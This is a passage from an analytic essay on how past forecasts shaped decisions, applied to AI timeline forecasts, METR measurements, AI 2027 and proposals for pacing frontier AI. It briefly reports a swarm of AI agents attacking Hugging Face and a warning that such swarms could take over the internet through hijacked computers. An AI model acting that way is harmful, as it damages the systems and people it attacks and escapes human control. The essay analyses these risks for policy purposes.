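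The best protection against this bias is to compare decision-makers who faced the same uncertainty at the same time but acted differently. Seattle refused a share of plants 4 and 5 while 88 utilities signed, and Britain planned to vaccinate only high-risk groups against swine flu while the United States tried to vaccinate everyone. Such comparisons do not measure how common failure is, and Seattle may have been unusual in other ways. But they are stronger evidence about the value of an independent forecast or a smaller commitment than a list of disasters with shared features.

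### Forecasts that came after the decision

Another objection is that officials often use forecasts to defend decisions they have already made, so more accurate numbers would have changed little in those cases. Craig and colleagues note that a study can serve as a technical "fig leaf" for a self-interested choice or let a politician delay a decision.

The clearest example is Carter's use of the CIA's oil report to promote his energy plan. The agency's analysts had no idea that their report would play a central part in that effort. A month later, an international group called the Workshop on Alternative Energy Strategies published its own warning about oil supplies. The experts in Greenberger's survey gave the two studies identical grades for quality, but Carter never cited the later one, probably because he had already made his case.

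Other forecasts also arrived late. Chinese leaders were considering a one-child rule before Song briefed them, and British ministers had largely changed course before Imperial published its report. Most of the detailed projections for 1.5°C came after the Paris negotiators chose that limit. *Domesticating models* (Engelmann, Montgomery and colleagues, 2022) traces how British newspapers presented COVID-19 modelling. Early coverage treated the modelling's uncertainty as a reason to wait, but as public pressure for action grew, politicians and the press began to stress the timing of interventions. This suggests that politics affected how people read the models, although newspaper coverage can't establish why ministers acted.

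The objection is much weaker for the Washington reactors. Most of the 88 utilities signed because they expected a shortage, and Seattle declined after seeing a different forecast. Bonneville also withheld its conservation study until after the deadline, and an agency has little reason to withhold evidence that could not affect anyone's decision. In China, an exaggerated forecast of births helped slow the relaxation of the one-child policy, long after the policy was adopted.

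A forecast that only supported an existing plan could still affect the plan's size or timing, as Song's projections probably did in China and Imperial's in Britain.

A better forecast would probably have helped least in India. The sterilization campaign there peaked after a record harvest had already discredited the famine forecasts, and it collapsed only after voters removed Indira Gandhi's government.

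## What carries over to forecasts about AI

AI forecasters mostly extrapolate trends, survey researchers or write scenarios. The trends include computing power, company revenue and scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. One widely used trend comes from METR, an independent evaluation organisation, which estimates how long a coding task AI models can reliably complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut an estimate of this trend's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which raises the implied growth from about 4.5-fold a year to eightfold. The three work at the AI Futures Project, which published the best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025.

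### Decisions that followed AI forecasts

The clearest case comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warned that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The forecast made this commitment urgent, although the attack alone might have justified it.

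In November Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. The company also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to improve later ones.

The evidence that forecasts have moved governments is weaker. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, but no known decision followed from it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's.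 The accord came about two weeks after the first essay, but that does not show that the forecast caused it.

### Trends that break upwards

Electricity demand fell below its trend because people responded to higher prices. AI trends also depend on how people respond, but the largest recent departure from trend was upwards, and AI caused much of it. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and estimated in November 2026 that the company was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2^0.8) (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance.

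The surprise depends on an uncertain measurement. METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and if the figure were 1.3, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times. Still, anyone who had learned from the 1970s that rapid growth always slows would probably have been wrong about AI in 2026, so the general finding carries over but its direction does not.

How far the acceleration can go depends on what kinds of tasks make up AI research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. They call AI transformative but expect the pace of its effects on society to depend more on institutions than on capabilities.

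Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects it by 2030. He argues that AI research needs little new theory and mostly rewards persistent work on well-defined problems, which is how AI solved one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. That success is strong evidence of AI's ability, but a computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas researchers may have to train a large model to learn whether an idea works at scale.

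### Experts who were too slow

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, and in 2022 she asked a new group the same questions. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares their median answers with events up to 2023. The table adds a later result for mathematics.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker at World Series-winning level | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
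| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

The 2016 group looked well calibrated when Alexander graded it, with forecasts that were too early for six milestones and too late for six. In the 2022 survey, nine milestones came sooner than the median forecast and none came later. ChatGPT reached five of those nine three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

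Many respondents probably had no settled view of when human-level AI would arrive. In 2016 the median date was 2061 when Grace asked about "every task" and 2138 when she asked about every occupation. The typical milestone date also moved three years later between the surveys, as if people were partly choosing a comfortable distance from the present. Utilities in the 1970s similarly kept using an old growth rate, but their forecasts were too high.

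Earlier AI forecasters had erred in the opposite direction. According to a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker (Muehlhauser 2016), the mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion in scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to around 1994. But people often exaggerate the period's optimism. A 1970 magazine article quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting human-level intelligence within eight years, but he said the quotation was made up. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% thought human-level AI was more than 50 years away.

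Pessimistic assessments also steered policy. In 1966 an advisory committee found no immediate prospect of machine translation of general scientific text, and the US government cancelled all its funding for the field. After James Lighthill's critical report in 1973, Britain ended support for AI research at all but two universities. The 1966 committee was right about the near future, but a technology may deserve research even when it is not imminent.

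### Simple methods and shared evidence

Simple baselines are worth considering in AI forecasting too, because the AI Futures Project's complex model had given so little weight to the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues responded by comparing it with several simpler methods. They forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, meaning the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's skill at choosing research directions gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The complex model, restricted to cases that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

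The narrow range shouldn't inspire much confidence, because the forecasters ran these calculations after the surprise and several of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how METR's report led many people to reconsider their dates at once. Responding to new evidence is sensible, but if METR's estimate is wrong, many of these forecasts will be wrong together.

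The evidence of skill is better for short-range questions. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a formula based only on how often similar events had happened. Their advantage was smaller on the AI questions, perhaps because those were harder.

### *AI 2027* as a scenario and a forecast

Readers still treat scenarios as forecasts, and *AI 2027* encouraged this by filling its story with numerical predictions, which its forecasters later scored. But 2027 was only their most likely year when they published it, and their median dates were later.

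In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They had forecast a score of 85% on a coding benchmark by mid-2025, and the best model got 74.5%. However, OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their forecast of $18 billion a year. By July 2026, the overall pace was closer to 75% of what they had predicted.

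In *AI 2027*, AI advances from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. If progress since April 2025 runs at 65% of the scenario's pace, that period falls between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75% it falls between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. METR's November estimate then implied that AI's contribution to its own progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Someone who had dismissed the scenario in February because its benchmark forecasts were too fast would have missed this.

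The AI Futures forecasters have revised their dates in both directions, which is a better sign than the utilities' nine cuts in a row. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation had moved to late 2029 before the April 2026 update brought it forward to mid-2028. By November, all of them expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

### Companies forecasting their own products

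Like the utilities, AI developers have a large financial stake in the future they forecast. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei was warning of danger while Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public and told investors its potential market was worth $30 trillion. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the sale.

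The direction of the bias is harder to identify than it was for the utilities. A warning that AI will soon be extremely powerful can attract investors, but it can also lead to regulation. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the day it announced its waiting period, though a single day's rise is weak evidence. Amodei could be sincere and still choose remedies that benefit Anthropic. That possibility is a better reason for outside checks than any guess about his motives.

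In the earlier cases, rival forecasters mattered when somebody could force the original forecasters to answer them, and this finding carries over well to AI. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish the bank. METR's report gave outsiders a check on Anthropic's claims, but METR depends on Anthropic for access and can't fine it. Amodei's November proposals would legally require embedded evaluators, which would partly answer Karpf's objection.

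Unlike the utilities' forecasts of high demand, AI forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Investors who expect powerful AI buy the chips that developers need to build it. A company has a reason to hurry if it expects a rival to automate research soon. Amodei concedes that Anthropic accelerates the field when it is ahead. A forecast of fast progress could therefore come true partly because it sped up a dangerous race.

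### The dispute over extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone. There are no similar past events from which to derive a rate, and no theory from which to calculate one, so the estimates are guesses. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records, and few participants changed their minds after months of argument.

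A good track record would not show whether a forecaster's very small probabilities are accurate. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If about 1% of events are less likely than that, this forecaster is wrong only about those events, and loses about 0.01 points on each under a common scoring rule. Averaged over all events, the gap between the two forecasters is about 0.0001 points. Random variation in an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so it takes around 1/0.0001², or 100 million, forecasts to detect the difference.

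This is a strong argument against treating 3% as a measurement, but it does not show that the risk is small. A reader's comment under the essay points out that, given the uncertainty, the risk could be high as well as low. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. They favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter reasonably asks whether those policies would also be good enough if the risk were high.

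Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities let people see who is consistently accurate. That is true for forecasts of AI milestones, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept, but not for forecasts of extinction. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused them of failing to understand probability as a degree of belief. This misses their argument, because they do not object in principle to giving unique events a probability.

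The swine flu case supports a middle position. Officials refused to state a number, but politicians acted on an imagined one anyway. Under the cost-loss rule, a measure that costs 1% of the loss it would avoid looks worthwhile if the probability of that loss is 3% and wasteful if it is 0.38%, so these estimates don't settle whether to adopt it. They can still support a measure that costs less than 0.38% of the loss, since it would be worthwhile at either probability.

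### Comparisons with climate and COVID-19

Cumulative CO2 emissions give a fairly good estimate of warming, but no comparable law links computing power or benchmark scores to danger. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. Kokotajlo had cut that requirement from three years to one because a new Claude model impressed him. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, this change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

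People often compare the International AI Safety Report, which about 30 countries backed, to the IPCC's work. The comparison is useful for the process, since governments get a shared account of the evidence that no company controls. But AI assessors have no equivalent of the estimate of warming per tonne of emissions. Climate scientists can also use a world without efforts to cut emissions as a baseline. According to another comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful.

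In 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, compared people who dismissed AI progress with those who dismissed COVID-19 while cases were growing exponentially. The analogy is a good reason not to wait until the damage is obvious. It is less useful as a forecast, because infections grow through a process that epidemiologists understand, while AI progress depends partly on investment and new ideas. When AI does AI research, progress leads to more progress, much as infections lead to more infections, but nobody has measured this feedback nearly as well as the spread of a virus.

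MIRI commissioned its 2013 review of long-range planning to learn how to prepare for AI decades ahead. The review found the mathematician Norbert Wiener's mid-century fears of mass unemployment from automation naive even for their time, and dismissed several other cases as uninformative. It examined only a few cases and drew no confident conclusions. Caution is still reasonable, because none of the nine cases here involved a technology that could speed up its own development.

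### A two-year program and an uncertain date

Committing in stages should carry over best, because it doesn't require an accurate date. Forecasters disagree about dates. In a debate introduced in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

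Suppose that at the start of 2027 a government is considering a program to protect power and water systems from AI agents, which would take two years to complete. If the program is finished early, it costs $1 billion in interest and upkeep for each year before the danger arrives, and if it is finished late, each year of danger without it costs $10 billion. The danger is equally likely to arrive at the start of any year from 2028 to 2040.

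If the government starts at once, the program will be ready in 2029. It will be a year late if the danger comes in 2028, and otherwise it will sit idle for up to 11 years. The average cost of starting at once is $5.8 billion. If the government waits until the danger arrives, it will always go two years without protection, at a cost of $20 billion.

It could instead spend an extra $1 billion on designs, staff and legislation. That work takes a year and leaves one year of construction, which begins at an agreed trigger. The table gives average costs in billions of dollars, excluding the program itself, which costs the same in every case. A reliable trigger always comes a year before the danger.

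| When the danger may arrive | Start everything now | Prepare, reliable trigger | Prepare, trigger fails half the time | Wait for the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028–2030 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 7.7 | 20 |
| 2028–2040 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 6.4 | 20 |
| 2035–2040 | 8.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 20 |

Waiting until the danger arrives is the worst choice under every forecast. With the widest range of dates, preparing and then waiting for a trigger is better than starting everything now only if the trigger works at least 56% of the time. With the early dates, waiting for a trigger isn't worthwhile even if the trigger always works. The calculation assumes that the danger will arrive by 2040. If it might never arrive, the case for starting everything now is weaker, because the government could waste the program's entire cost.

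AI makes reliable triggers harder to design. If progress becomes twice as fast, a capability level that used to give a year's warning gives only six months, so the government has to set the trigger earlier. And if Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months is right, the two-year program won't be finished before the first attacks, whatever the government does. Only measures that can be set up quickly, such as outside evaluators or limits on how companies use new models, could help by then.

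This problem is behind a disagreement about how to slow AI down. Amodei wants the power to block models that reach dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap can slow progress even if nobody notices that a model has become dangerous, but it also restricts harmless research. The case for a cap is stronger when tests for dangerous capabilities are less reliable.

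Both sides see some value in a waiting period before companies use a new model for AI research. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, and Lifland estimates that this would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep working with the previous model. Amodei had hoped that slowing down would buy an extra year or two. The two-month and four-month estimates both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they do not independently confirm each other.

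In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI research. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says it is hard to predict how much automation will accelerate progress, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The request resembles the Northwest council's plan to pay for power plant sites and designs before deciding whether to build. People who accept Erdil's dates could support it as readily as those who accept Kokotajlo's, provided the preparation stayed cheap.
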